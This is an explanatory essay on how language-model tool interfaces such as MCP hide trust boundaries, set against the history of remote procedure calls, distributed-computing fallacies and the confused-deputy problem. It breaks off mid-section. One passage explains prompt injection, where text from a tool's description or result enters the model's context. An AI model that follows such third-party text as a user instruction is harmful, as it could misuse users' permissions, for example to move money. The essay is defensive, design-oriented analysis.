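# Location transparency and hidden trust boundaries in language model tool interfaces

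## What happens when a language model calls a tool?

Location transparency is a design in which the caller writes and sees the same call whether the code runs locally or on another machine. Engineers of distributed systems worked towards it from the 1970s on, and argued for decades over what it hides. The same design now appears in software built around language models. A language model produces text, so it needs other programs to do things such as look up an appointment or move money. Developers present these programs to the model as *tools*, which are functions with a name, a description and a set of arguments. An *agent* is an application that lets a model call tools repeatedly during a task. Many tools run on other people's machines, but the model usually receives a flat list of functions in which a remote service looks like part of the application.

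A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes between parties that answer to different people or hold different permissions. An office worker sends a contract across one by forwarding it to an outside law firm, and an agent sends a user's notes across one by passing them to a program from a developer the user has never met. Trust boundaries often don't coincide with the boundaries between machines. For example, a call that never leaves the user's laptop can still reach a stranger's code, and a remote call may go to another machine the user owns.

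### An assistant with three tools

Consider an assistant on someone's laptop. Its user types a request to pay the dentist for Tuesday's appointment. The assistant needs the name of the practice, which is in the calendar, and the amount, which the user jotted down in a note. Then it has to send the money. It has a tool for each job:

- `read_calendar` is a function inside the assistant. The company that makes the assistant wrote it, and a call to it never leaves the program.
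- `search_notes` is a separate program that the user installed on the same laptop. An independent developer wrote it.
- `send_payment` is a remote service. A payment company runs it on its own machines, with its own staff and under its own terms.

A call to `search_notes` crosses a trust boundary without leaving the computer. A call to `send_payment` crosses a trust boundary and a network.

### Host, client and server

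The assistant gets `search_notes` and `send_payment` through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to discover and call tools offered by servers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers started MCP in the summer of 2024 at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and that Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024. It also reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August as in January.

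The *host*, here the assistant, is the application that runs the model, holds the user's permissions and connects to servers. A *server* is a program that offers tools to the host, either as a local process or over the network. A *client* is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. The assistant therefore contains two clients, one for the notes program and one for the payment service. It needs no client for `read_calendar`, which is part of its own code.

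A "server" in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often runs on the user's computer rather than on a distant machine. The protocol's introductory guide uses the term for the program that supplies the data "regardless of where it runs", and gives a local and a remote example. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, starts a file-access server on the user's computer, while the software-monitoring company Sentry runs a server on its own platform.

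Most of the responsibility falls on the host. In the Model Context Protocol's architecture, the host controls which connections exist, enforces consent requirements and keeps the full conversation history. Servers should receive only the information they need, and should be unable to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. In the example, the payment company should learn only the payee and the amount. All traffic between the model and the servers passes through the host, which *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) describes as a broker.

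### One call from start to finish

The sequence begins before the user has typed anything. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its *tool definitions*. A tool definition is the name, description and argument schema that a server supplies and the model reads. The payment company's entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "title": "Send a payment",
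  "description": "Send money from the user's account to a payee",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee":  { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the recipient" },
      "amount": { "type": "string", "description": "Amount in euros, e.g. 40.00" }
    },
    "required": ["payee", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The payment company chose every word of this definition. The `inputSchema` follows JSON Schema, a standard for describing which fields a piece of data must have and their types. The optional `title` is for display to people. According to the tools page of the Model Context Protocol, a definition can also include icons, a schema for the output and *annotations*, which are descriptions of the tool's behavior supplied by the server. The page lists no field for the server's address or operator.

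Next, the host combines the tools of all connected servers into what the introductory guide calls a "unified tool registry" for the model. The guide's sample code does this with a short loop that appends each server's tools to a single list. The assistant itself adds `read_calendar` to that list. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, since tool names need to be unique only within one server. The specification recommends that the host tell such tools apart, for example with a prefix that identifies the server.

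The host then sends the list to the model along with the user's message. The definitions are now part of the *context*, the text a model reads when it produces its next output, which also includes tool results. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's programming interface builds a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the developer has written. A template that Anthropic has published places all the definitions under a single line, "Here are the functions available in JSONSchema format". Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, also documents that function descriptions go into the system message, where they count against the limit on how much text the model can take in.

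The model doesn't need the full list of tools at the start. OpenAI lets developers hold back rarely used tools and load them when the model needs them. Servers can also supply more than tool definitions. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announces that a server can publish *skills*, written guidance for multi-step work that Claude loads when a task requires it. Like tool definitions, skills add text by the server's author to the model's context.

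Suppose the model has already called `read_calendar` and `search_notes` and has the practice's name and the sum. It next outputs a structured request containing the name `send_payment` and two arguments. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text in a particular format. Microsoft stresses in its developer guide that it is up to the application to execute the call. The host can refuse the call or ask the user first. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

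If the host goes ahead, it looks up which connection belongs to the name `send_payment`, and the client for that connection sends this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": { "payee": "Harbour Dental", "amount": "40.00" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
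        "name": "ExampleAssistant", "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The first line names JSON-RPC, a small standard for writing a procedure call and its reply as JSON. RPC stands for *remote procedure call*, a call to code in another address space, usually on another machine, written like an ordinary function call. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The `_meta` block is there because the Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped its opening handshake and its sessions in the revision of 28 July 2026. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any of the payment company's machines can answer it without a record of earlier requests. The model wrote only the tool's name and the two arguments, and the host's software filled in the rest.

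The payment company's code now runs where the host cannot observe it. If the server needs something more before it can finish, such as a confirmation from the user, it replies that input is required, and the client sends the call again with the answer attached. Otherwise the server returns a result, typically a line of text such as "Paid 40.00 euros to Harbour Dental", with a flag that marks whether the tool failed. The host adds the text to the conversation as a new message. The model reads it and produces its next output, which may be another tool request or a reply to the user.

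When the assistant tells its user that the dentist has the money, its evidence is one sentence written by the payment company's software. By then, text from that company has entered the context twice, first as the tool's description and then as its result. Krakauer and Schaad point out that both are in natural language and share a context with the instructions that govern the agent. This mixture makes prompt injection possible, where a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user.

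### Two ways to carry the message

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two standard *transports*, or ways to carry messages between client and server. In one of them, *stdio* (standard input and output), the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine. The client writes JSON messages to the subprocess's input, one per line, and reads the replies from its output. The assistant launches `search_notes` this way, and closes its input stream to signal that the program should exit.

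The other transport, which `send_payment` uses, is for servers that run independently and can accept connections from many clients at once. With Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client sends each message as a separate web request to a single address. The server answers with one JSON object, or with a stream that carries progress reports before the final response. The client also copies the method and the tool's name into the request headers, so that equipment between the client and server can route the call without reading the body.

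Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, offered support for local servers in Claude Desktop but only promised toolkits for remote ones. The protocol's March 2025 revision replaced an earlier web transport with Streamable HTTP.

A transport determines how messages travel but not what they mean. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) states that "Protocol semantics are identical on every transport." The protocol itself therefore provides location transparency. If the payment company had shipped a program for the user's laptop instead of a web service, the `tools/call` message above could have been exactly the same.

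The host's developers do see a difference between local and remote servers. Their code has to start a local server and restart it after a crash, while a remote server requires authentication. To cancel a call, the client sends a cancellation message over stdio but closes the response stream over Streamable HTTP. Still, the transport is only a rough guide to where a server is. A Streamable HTTP server can run on the user's computer, and under the specification, such a server should accept connections only from that computer. Stdio's line-by-line format also works unchanged over a network connection.

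### What the model reads

The host's developers could draw up this table for the three tools:

| Tool | Where the code runs | Who is responsible for it | How the call travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_calendar` | Inside the host | The assistant's maker | Ordinary function call |
| `search_notes` | Separate process on the user's laptop | An independent developer | stdio |
| `send_payment` | The payment company's machines | The payment company | Streamable HTTP |

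The model reads something closer to this, in the format that Anthropic's interface uses:

```json
[
  {
    "name": "read_calendar",
    "description": "List the user's appointments on a given day",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "date": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["date"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "search_notes",
    "description": "Find notes that contain a word or phrase",
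    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["query"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "description": "Send money from the user's account to a payee",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "payee":  { "type": "string" },
        "amount": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["payee", "amount"]
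    }
  }
]
```

Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, but none of the information in the table's last three columns. A model may well infer from the word "payment" that a financial company is involved, but that is a guess based on wording chosen by whoever wrote the definition. The notes developer could release a new version that forwards every search to a web service without changing the entry for `search_notes`.

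MCP doesn't dictate how applications use their models or manage context, so a host could write the operator's name beside each tool or group the tools by where they run. The host already has the information to do this, because it must track which connection each tool belongs to in order to deliver calls. In the guide's sample code, the host gives the model the merged list without that information.

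## Why were remote calls made to look local, and what did that hide?

In the early 1980s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center had powerful workstations and a large network, but only a small group of communication experts wrote programs that ran across several machines. In *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, Birrell and Nelson (1984) aimed to get more people writing such programs by making a call to another machine work like an ordinary procedure call. Every programmer already knew how to call a procedure, which is a named piece of code that takes arguments and returns a result.

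Besides convenience, Lampson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Calls*, wanted to shield programmers from transmission errors, concurrency and *partial failure*. In a partial failure, one part of a system fails while others continue, and the caller cannot tell which part failed or how much work was done. Lampson expected that programmers could ignore most of these problems if remote calls behaved exactly like local ones.

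Birrell and Nelson wanted to remove the unnecessary difficulties of distributed programming and leave those they considered fundamental, including timing and the independent failure of components. Still, they followed a rule that remote calls should behave as much like local calls as possible. They chose procedure calls over messages mainly because the language they used, Mesa, relied on procedures, and they expected messages to raise much the same problems.

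### How Birrell and Nelson's calls worked

A remote call in their system goes through these steps:

1. The calling program makes an ordinary local call to a *stub*, generated local code that stands in for the remote procedure.
2. The stub packs the arguments and the identity of the procedure into one or more packets. A communications library sends them and waits for an answer.
3. On the other machine, a second copy of the library passes the packets to a server stub, which unpacks them and makes an ordinary local call to the real procedure.
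4. The result travels back along the same path, and the caller's stub returns it to the calling program.

The programmer writes no code for packing arguments or sending packets. A tool named Lupine generates both stubs from an interface module, which is mainly a list of procedure names with the types of their arguments and results. If someone moved the caller and the procedure onto one machine and linked them directly, without the stubs, the program would still work.

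Before the first call, the caller has to find a server, a step called *binding*. Servers register in Grapevine, a database with copies on several machines. Grapevine keeps separate entries for the two parts of an interface's name, the type, such as "mail server", and the instance, which is one particular mail server. The caller's library looks up the instance's network address and contacts that machine, which replies with a unique identifier for its interface. Every later call carries this identifier. A server that crashes and restarts gets a new identifier, so the next call fails and the caller learns that there was an interruption. Grapevine also restricts who can register a name, so an arbitrary user can't pose as the mail server and intercept messages.

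Networks lose packets, so the sending machine retransmits each packet until it receives an acknowledgment. The server may therefore receive the same request twice, so Birrell and Nelson gave every call an identifier containing the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number that rises with each call. The server's library stores the last number from each process and discards any request whose number isn't higher. In the simplest case a call needs only two packets, since the result acknowledges the request and the next request acknowledges the result.

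### What the caller learned after a crash

If a call returns, Birrell and Nelson's system guarantees that the procedure ran exactly once. If the server crashes or the network breaks, the library raises an exception, and the procedure has run either once or not at all. The caller cannot find out which, nor whether the server or the network failed. This hardly matters for a request to read a file, but a program that called `send_payment` would not know whether the payment had been made.

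Most communication packages of the time limited how long a call could last. Birrell and Nelson set no limit because local calls have none. While a caller waits, its machine occasionally probes the server's machine, and the caller keeps waiting as long as the server's machine responds. If the server's code is stuck in an endless loop, a remote call can therefore hang forever, just as a local call can.

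The stubs also hid a large difference in speed. Birrell and Nelson timed 12,000 calls to each of several test procedures between two workstations on a lightly loaded local network. They then timed the same calls with caller and procedure on one machine:

| Test procedure | Remote call, median (microseconds) | Local call (microseconds) | Remote time divided by local time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments or results | 1,097 | 9 | 122 |
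| Ten arguments and ten results | 1,278 | 17 | 75 |
| One 100-word array each way | 2,926 | 98 | 30 |

A loop that makes a thousand empty calls would take about nine milliseconds locally and more than a second remotely, although the source code is the same. Birrell and Nelson calculated that transmission took only 131 of the 1,097 microseconds in an empty remote call, so a faster network alone would not have closed the gap.

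### Early objections

Schantz (1975) objected to the idea long before Birrell and Nelson built their system. *A Commentary on Procedure Calling as a Network Protocol* responded to a proposal to base network computing on procedure calls. Schantz argued that it would be a mistake to blur the line between local and remote calls, because a local call often takes a single machine instruction. Schantz also argued that a program would struggle to recover from a malfunction if another program controlled it by running its procedures. Schantz preferred independent programs that exchange requests and replies as messages.

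Schantz wanted messages to work the same way within and between machines, but objected to using local communication as the pattern for both. Schantz argued that purely local programs would benefit from the defensive habits programmers had learned from working with unreliable networks.

Andrew Tanenbaum and Robbert van Renesse proposed a test for remote procedure calls in *A Critique of the Remote Procedure Call Paradigm* (1988), which Meiklejohn (2016) quotes at length in *Remote Procedure Call*. One programmer writes a main program and another writes the procedures it calls, both assuming that everything will run on one computer. After they have finished testing and left their jobs, their managers have to spread the program across several machines, using automatically generated stubs. Tanenbaum and van Renesse expected a great deal to go wrong. For example, a server might complete an operation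 but crash before replying. The client's stub would time out and resend the request, and the restarted server could perform the operation again.

Fixing such problems means changing the code, which gives up the transparency. Tanenbaum and van Renesse asked whether a partly transparent call was any better than a mechanism designed for remote use from the start. Day (2018), in *Re-Reading Tanenbaum's Critique of RPC 30 Years Later*, argues that their critique didn't go far enough. A procedure depends on its programming language for rules about which variables it can access and how it receives arguments. Remote procedure calls came without those rules, so in Day's view they should not be called procedure calls.

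These objections did little to slow adoption. In a 1992 online discussion, Tanenbaum's *Have we learned anything in the last 20 years?* listed "RPC is a good idea to base your system on" among the statements that most researchers in the field accepted. Some replies disagreed, including one from a researcher who would believe it only if a remote call could finish in under ten microseconds.

### Four differences between local and remote calls

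By the early 1990s, many programmers were organizing their software into *objects*, which combine data with the operations that other code may perform on it. Standards such as CORBA (Common Object Request Broker Architecture) extended the remote procedure call to objects, so a programmer would write the same code to use an object whether it was in the same program or on another continent. Developers could design an application without thinking about location, then decide where each object should run, and only at the end test what happened when machines or networks failed.

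In *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994), Waldo, Wyant and colleagues at Sun Microsystems argued that this plan would fail. They saw it as the latest round of a cycle. About every ten years, they wrote, designers notice that there are few distributed applications, blame the programming model, and rebuild network communication around whatever model is in fashion. In their account, the difficulty came from four differences between local and remote computing, not from communication.

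The most obvious difference is *latency*, the delay between making a call and getting its result. Waldo and colleagues estimated that remote calls were 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than local ones, a far wider gap than Birrell and Nelson had measured a decade earlier. Based on trends in processors and networks, they expected the gap to stay as wide or grow. Developers who ignore the gap may design a program that sends so many messages that no later tuning can make it fast. Waldo and colleagues acknowledged that hardware might improve, and that tools could show developers which objects communicate most so that they could move those objects onto the same machine. If latency were the only difference, they wrote, reasonable people could disagree about whether to hide it.

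Local and remote calls also differ in memory access. Programs often refer to data by a *pointer*, the data's address in the computer's memory, which is meaningless on another machine. Either the system must control every access to memory, or programmers must know which accesses are remote. A language without ordinary pointers could hide the difference completely, but its users would have to learn a new style of programming. Waldo and colleagues thought the greatest danger was promising programmers uniform access without enforcing it, because they would then use pointers where they don't work. Birrell and Nelson had avoided this problem by having Lupine check for arguments that relied on shared memory.

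Partial failure is harder to hide. When something fails on a single computer, either the whole application fails together or the operating system can detect what happened. Even if a local procedure ends in an error, the caller can tell how much of its work it did. Two machines on a network have no common observer, so the caller cannot tell a broken cable from a crash of the remote computer. A better stub cannot solve this, because it runs on the caller's side and has no more information than the caller does.

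The last difference is *concurrency*, the handling of several activities at once. Many clients may call a remote object in an order that nobody controls. Programs on one computer can also run activities in parallel, but their programmers can impose an order when they need one. A single operating system can also coordinate these activities and help them recover from errors, while machines on a network have no central point that can do this.

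Waldo and colleagues concluded that a system could in principle hide differences in latency and memory access, but that hiding partial failure and concurrency did not seem logically possible. They argued the second point from the lack of a common observer and gave no formal proof.

### The price of one model for both

Designers can still give local and remote objects the same kind of interface. Waldo and colleagues saw only two ways to do this and asked what the drawbacks would be.

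If developers designed every interface as if all objects were local, the interfaces would be simple but would contain nothing to help callers recover from a partial failure. Programs would work until part of the network broke, then fail in ways nobody had prepared for.

Alternatively, developers could design every interface as if all objects were remote. Each operation would need defined behavior for interruptions and simultaneous calls, even in an object that never leaves a single program. This is safer, but it makes local and distributed programming equally hard, when the purpose of a single model was to make distributed programming as easy as local programming. Schantz had recommended something close to this in 1975, expecting local programs to become more reliable as a result, but Waldo and colleagues expected programmers to refuse the extra work.

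### Why better components don't help

A defender of transparency could reply that reliability depends on the quality of the components, so the interface can stay the same and customers who need a more robust system can buy better ones. Waldo and colleagues answered this argument with an example involving a queue.

A developer buys a well-tested queue from a vendor. One application puts work requests into it, and another takes them out and does the work. The first application keeps crashing because the queue sometimes takes too long to respond, so the developer changes the application to retry each request until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but some jobs run two, three or four times. Some of the requests that timed out had reached the queue, and retrying them added more copies.

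The developer demands that the vendor remove the duplicates. The vendor can't, because the entries are plain values, and the queue can't distinguish a retry from a second, identical job. Similarly, two payments of 40 euros to the same dentist might be one payment sent twice or payments for two appointments. Giving each request an ID would solve this, but the queue's interface is an industry standard with no place for one, so no vendor can fix the problem by writing better code.

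Birrell and Nelson's call identifiers would not have prevented these duplicates either. They let the server discard duplicate packets from the same call. When the application abandons a call and makes it again, the library assigns a new sequence number, so the server treats the retry as new work. Only the application has the information that the two calls are for the same job, so it has to supply an ID shared by both calls, and the interface must have a field for it.

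Another example from Waldo and colleagues shows that retrying an operation can do harm even when it seems safe to repeat. An operation is *idempotent* if carrying it out several times with the same arguments has the same effect as carrying it out once. Removing a name from a shared directory seems idempotent, since a name that is already gone can't be removed again. But suppose a client removes a name and loses its connection before the reply arrives. Another client then adds the same name for a different purpose. When the first client reconnects and tries again, it deletes the new entry. To make removal fully reliable, the directory's interface would need an operation that locks the directory while a client changes it.

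An interface can limit speed in the same way. Suppose a set stores remote objects without duplicates. If the interface has no way to test whether two references point to the same object, the set has to query its members over the network to check for duplicates. The slowest connection determines how long this takes, however fast the members' own code is.

### What happened to network files

The queue is a made-up example, but Waldo and colleagues also had a real one from their own company, Sun's Network File System (NFS). NFS lets programs access files on a server through the operations they already use for a local disk, such as open, read, write and close, so existing programs can use remote files without changes.

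Those programs had been designed for a world in which file errors were rare and serious, such as a full disk or a disk crash. NFS added a new and more common problem, a server that doesn't answer. Since the designers kept the old interface, administrators had to choose between two imperfect settings:

- With a *soft mount*, the program receives an error when the server doesn't respond. Programs that don't expect such errors can easily corrupt their files. Administrators tried to prevent this by adjusting time limits and the number of retries, without success. By 1994 they seldom used soft mounts, and then mainly for files that programs only read.
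- With a *hard mount*, the program waits until the server is available again. Files are safer, but one crashed server can freeze many workstations, including some that seem to have nothing to do with it. Hard mounts had nevertheless become almost universal.

Waldo and colleagues traced both problems to the interface, which came from an environment where partial failure could not occur. They conceded that NFS was arguably the most successful distributed application yet, but argued that its unreliability confined it to fairly small groups of machines in one place and under one administration. A human administrator there noticed crashes and restored order, which the interface could not do. The account draws on experience at Sun and includes no measurements, so we can't tell from it how often either setting caused damage. But it does show that a transparent design can succeed when someone outside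 the software handles the failures.

### Marking objects as local or remote

Waldo and colleagues proposed that developers decide whether other code will use each kind of object locally or remotely, and state this in the object's definition. An interface for remote use would include operations that help callers recover from partial failure. Tools could then generate full network code for remote objects and much simpler code for local ones. If an object had to serve both purposes, developers would split it into two objects, which could share code but would have different interfaces so that programmers always knew which kind they were calling.

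The proposal did not require separate languages to describe local and remote interfaces. It also left room for a "middle ground" of programs that run separately on the same computer. Calls between such programs are slower than calls within one program, and pointers from one program don't work in another. But a single operating system manages both sides, so it can avoid partial failure and the uncertainty that comes with it. These calls can therefore resemble local ones much more closely than network calls can.

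The `search_notes` program in the earlier example belongs in this category. If it crashes, the laptop's operating system can report the crash to the assistant. But if the program starts forwarding searches to a web service, the assistant loses that assurance, because each search then has the uncertainty of a remote call even though the interface still looks local.

### Remote exceptions in Java

Two of the paper's authors soon had the chance to apply their advice. Wollrath, Riggs and Waldo (1996), in *A Distributed Object Model for the Java System*, presented Remote Method Invocation (RMI), which lets programs in the Java language call objects on other machines. Their example is a bank account, which in slightly shortened form looks like this:

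```java
public interface BankAccount extends Remote {
    float balance() throws RemoteException;
    void deposit(float amount) throws RemoteException;
    void withdraw(float amount) throws RemoteException, OverdrawnException;
}
```

The words `extends Remote` mark the account as an object that other machines can call. Each operation's `throws` clause lists the errors it may raise. An `OverdrawnException` comes from the bank's own code and means the account holds too little money. A `RemoteException` means communication failed, and the caller learns almost nothing about whether the operation took place. Java's compiler rejects a program that calls `deposit` without handling the `RemoteException` or declaring that it passes the error on.

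In RMI, a programmer still writes a remote call such as `acct.deposit(243.50)` the same way as a call on any other Java object. RMI puts the difference between remote and local into the object's *type*, the description that the compiler checks.

Every Java object has an `equals` operation for comparing it with another object, but the language's definition of `equals` doesn't allow for a `RemoteException`. An RMI object's `equals` therefore can't contact another machine to compare contents. It only checks whether two references point to the same remote object.

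A declared exception makes the programmer aware of an uncertain outcome but doesn't resolve it. Wollrath and colleagues acknowledged that their bank account was not safe to retry. If a deposit fails with a `RemoteException`, the client has to check the account's actual state before retrying. They suggested solving this with transactions, in which either every operation takes effect or none does. The interface above doesn't provide transactions, and `deposit` has no field for a request ID.

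Programmers can also ignore the warning. In *Language Design for Distributed Objects*, Cook, Tilevich and colleagues (2009) pointed out that programmers can satisfy the compiler with an empty error handler, which catches the exception and does nothing. They judged that RMI hides the network in exactly the way Waldo and colleagues had criticized. The rule also has gaps. The specification, *Java Remote Method Invocation*, allows an operation to declare a more general error such as `java.lang.Exception`, which doesn't mention the network. The software company SAP dropped the requirement on one of its Java platforms, and its *Defining a Remote Interface* tells developers that they need not declare `RemoteException`.

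Cook and colleagues proposed a different way to make remote calls visible. Programmers would group several calls in a marked block of code, and the system would send the whole block to the server in one trip. This saves time and simplifies partial failure. If the network fails before the block is sent, none of its remote operations run. Otherwise they all run, unless one of them raises an error itself. With separate calls, the network could fail after only some of them had run. Even with a block, the caller may not know whether the operations ran if the server's reply is lost.

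### How far does the criticism hold?

Waldo and colleagues predicted that distributed object systems that ignored the four differences were "doomed to failure". Remote procedure calls themselves did not fail. In 2016, Meiklejohn described them as still one of the most widely used ways to write distributed applications, and named Apache Thrift, Google's gRPC and Twitter's Finagle among the tools in use at the time.

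But this success is weak evidence for transparency, because some of these tools had given it up. According to Meiklejohn, the makers of newer frameworks such as Finagle and gRPC advertise that they don't try to hide that a call is remote. In Finagle, a call returns a *future*, a placeholder for a result that may arrive later or not at all, and gRPC works similarly. Meiklejohn objects that this brings back the problem of soft mounts, since programmers again have to deal with a range of network errors. But soft mounts sent unfamiliar errors to programs written without a network in mind, whereas someone who writes a program with Finagle knows from the beginning that calls can fail.

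The undated essay *Your computer is a distributed system* defends transparency by pointing to the ordinary computer. Its graphics card, storage devices and network card run their own programs and exchange messages over an internal network. Each can fail independently, and the other components detect these failures with timeouts. When a program reads from memory or disk, it in effect makes a remote call to other hardware and waits for the answer. Almost no programmer has to think about this, so the essay suggests that larger systems might one day hide their distribution equally well.

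The example shows that a distributed system can look like a single machine. It conflicts with the argument of Waldo and colleagues less than it seems to, because they attributed the simplicity of local computing to a central manager that can detect failures. An operating system can often repair a fault or stop the affected program, and a stopped program doesn't have to decide whether to retry. The maker of an assistant has no such control over a payment company's machines.

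The criticism holds up best on lost replies. A caller that gets no answer cannot tell whether the work was done. It can recover safely only if the interface lets it find out or repeat the request without harm. This problem doesn't depend on the hardware of 1994. Birrell and Nelson, who favored transparency, stated the same limit when they guaranteed that a failed call has run "either once or not at all". The wider claims about which systems would fail have less support because they rest mostly on the history of one file system.

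The harm comes from giving a remote operation an interface that makes sense only if the caller always learns the outcome. Remote and local calls can still look the same in code. RMI uses the same notation for both, and Waldo and colleagues were willing to describe both in one interface language.

The four differences also account only for programs that are meant to cooperate. A server can return a false result without causing a delay, an invalid pointer or a `RemoteException`.

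## How did older systems handle callers and servers that did not trust each other?

Waldo and colleagues did not include trust in their list of four differences, but their definition of distributed computing raises the issue. They wrote that when a program calls another machine, nothing is known about the recipient except that it supports a particular interface. They meant that its hardware and programming language are unknown, but so are who runs it and whether that party will keep data private and return honest results. Other engineers had already started working on these problems.

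### Two mistaken assumptions about networks

Engineers at Sun Microsystems, where Waldo and colleagues worked, kept a list of false assumptions that people make when they first build a distributed application. It became known as the *fallacies of distributed computing*:

1. The network never fails.
2. Messages arrive instantly.
3. The network can carry any amount of data.
4. The network is secure.
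5. The network's layout stays the same.
6. There is one administrator.
7. Sending data costs nothing.
8. Every part of the network works the same way.

Accounts of the list's origin differ. *21 years and counting of ‘eight fallacies of distributed computing’* (2025), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, credits the first four fallacies to Bill Joy and Tom Lyon, the next three to L. Peter Deutsch and the last to James Gosling. In a 2021 interview, SE Radio's *L. Peter Deutsch on the Fallacies of Distributed Computing*, Deutsch recalled arriving at Sun in late 1991, when the first four were already known, and adding the other four before leaving in early 1993. If he is right, the whole list existed before Waldo and colleagues published their paper.

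The fourth fallacy is about trust. Deutsch recalled that much of the networking of the early 1990s took place inside technology companies and research centers, within fairly well-established trust boundaries. This may be why a 1994 paper could examine remote calls so closely without addressing whether the other side was honest.

The sixth fallacy had less to do with trust at first. Deutsch explained it with the example of employees at Sun who moved offices and took their devices with them, so no single administrator could keep up. Rotem-Gal-Oz's *Fallacies of Distributed Computing Explained* applies it to systems that several companies run together, where the other administrators may have their own agendas and rules. In one case, a web application needed full permissions, but the company hosting it allowed only limited ones, so the application had to change.

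Deutsch would now add a ninth fallacy, that "the party that you're communicating with is trustworthy". The other party may do harm on purpose or without knowing it, for instance because its computer is infected. A secure network doesn't prevent this, because a message can arrive unaltered from the right sender and still cause damage when the recipient's software processes it.

### Proving who is calling

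Security was a major aim of Birrell and Nelson a decade before Waldo's paper. Earlier protocols on Xerox's network did not protect data in transit, and programs sent even passwords unencrypted. Birrell and Nelson's system could encrypt calls, although their published timings don't include encryption. It also let callers reach only the procedures a server had explicitly offered. They rejected a slightly faster design because it would have opened almost any procedure on the server's machine to unchecked calls.

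Birrell (1984), in *Secure Communication Using Remote Procedure Calls*, described the encryption in detail. A program first creates a *conversation* between two named parties, then passes it along as an argument. If the assistant from the dentist example used this system, its code might look like this:

```
conv ← RPC.CreateConv[from: "assistant", to: "payments", key: assistantKey]
receipt ← Payments.Send[thisConv: conv, payee: "Harbour Dental", amount: 40]
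```

The stubs detect the conversation and have the communications library encrypt the call, so the programmer never deals with encryption. The server can get the caller's name from the library. The code shows which party the assistant intends to reach, though it still doesn't show where the payment service runs.

Both parties have to trust Grapevine, the database that also helps callers find servers. Grapevine stores a secret key for each party and uses these keys to introduce the two to each other:

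1. The assistant's machine sends Grapevine both names and a number that it has never used before.
2. Grapevine creates a new key for the conversation. It puts this key, the assistant's name and the time into a small message, the *authenticator*, and encrypts it with the payment service's secret key.
3. Grapevine returns the authenticator and the conversation key, along with the payment service's name and the number from step 1. It encrypts the whole reply with the assistant's secret key. The number proves that the reply isn't a recording of an older one.
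4. The assistant passes the authenticator to the payment service, which decrypts it. Only Grapevine and the payment service have the key needed to create it, so the payment service can conclude that Grapevine gave the conversation key to the assistant.

The time in the authenticator limits its use to a few hours, in case someone steals a secret key.

The caller can then be sure that only the party it named will carry out the call, and the server learns the caller's true name. An intruder can't read a call, alter it or make it run twice. Birrell did not try to stop intruders from blocking calls or studying traffic patterns. He also acknowledged in the 1984 draft that an intruder who swapped two neighboring blocks of encrypted data might go undetected, a flaw he had not yet repaired.

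Birrell advised the two parties to rely on these guarantees only as far as they trusted the authentication service, the encryption and "each other". For example, an authenticated payment company can still keep the money and falsely report that it paid the dentist.

The system also gave little help with delegation. Suppose the payment service needs a bank to carry out part of the assistant's request. Forwarding what the assistant sent would not prove to the bank that the payment service is acting for the assistant. The assistant would have to start its own conversation with the bank and give the payment service the key. The payment service could then make any call to the bank that the assistant could make in that conversation, even though it needs permission for only one transfer.

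### The confused deputy

A program can misuse permissions even when everyone's identity is known. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from the late 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, which was stored in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file in the same directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. One customer entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

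The compiler was a *confused deputy*, a program that another party induces to misuse its legitimate permissions. It had one set of permissions from the customer who ran it and another from Tymshare, and it could not specify to the operating system which set to use for a particular file.

Hardy considered several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging information outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to use other directories. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could check for the billing file by name, but someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program choose which of its two sets of permissions to use. This worked for the compiler, but other programs soon needed more than two sets, and some permissions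 had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Engineers now call permissions *ambient authority* when a system applies them to whatever a program requests, without the program choosing which permission to use. The compiler had ambient authority over SYSX, so anyone who could influence the file name could use that authority, even though they could not have opened the file themselves.

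### References that carry permission

Hardy's solution was to use *capabilities*. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries permission to use it. Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea back to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. The difference is visible in how a customer would call the compiler:

```
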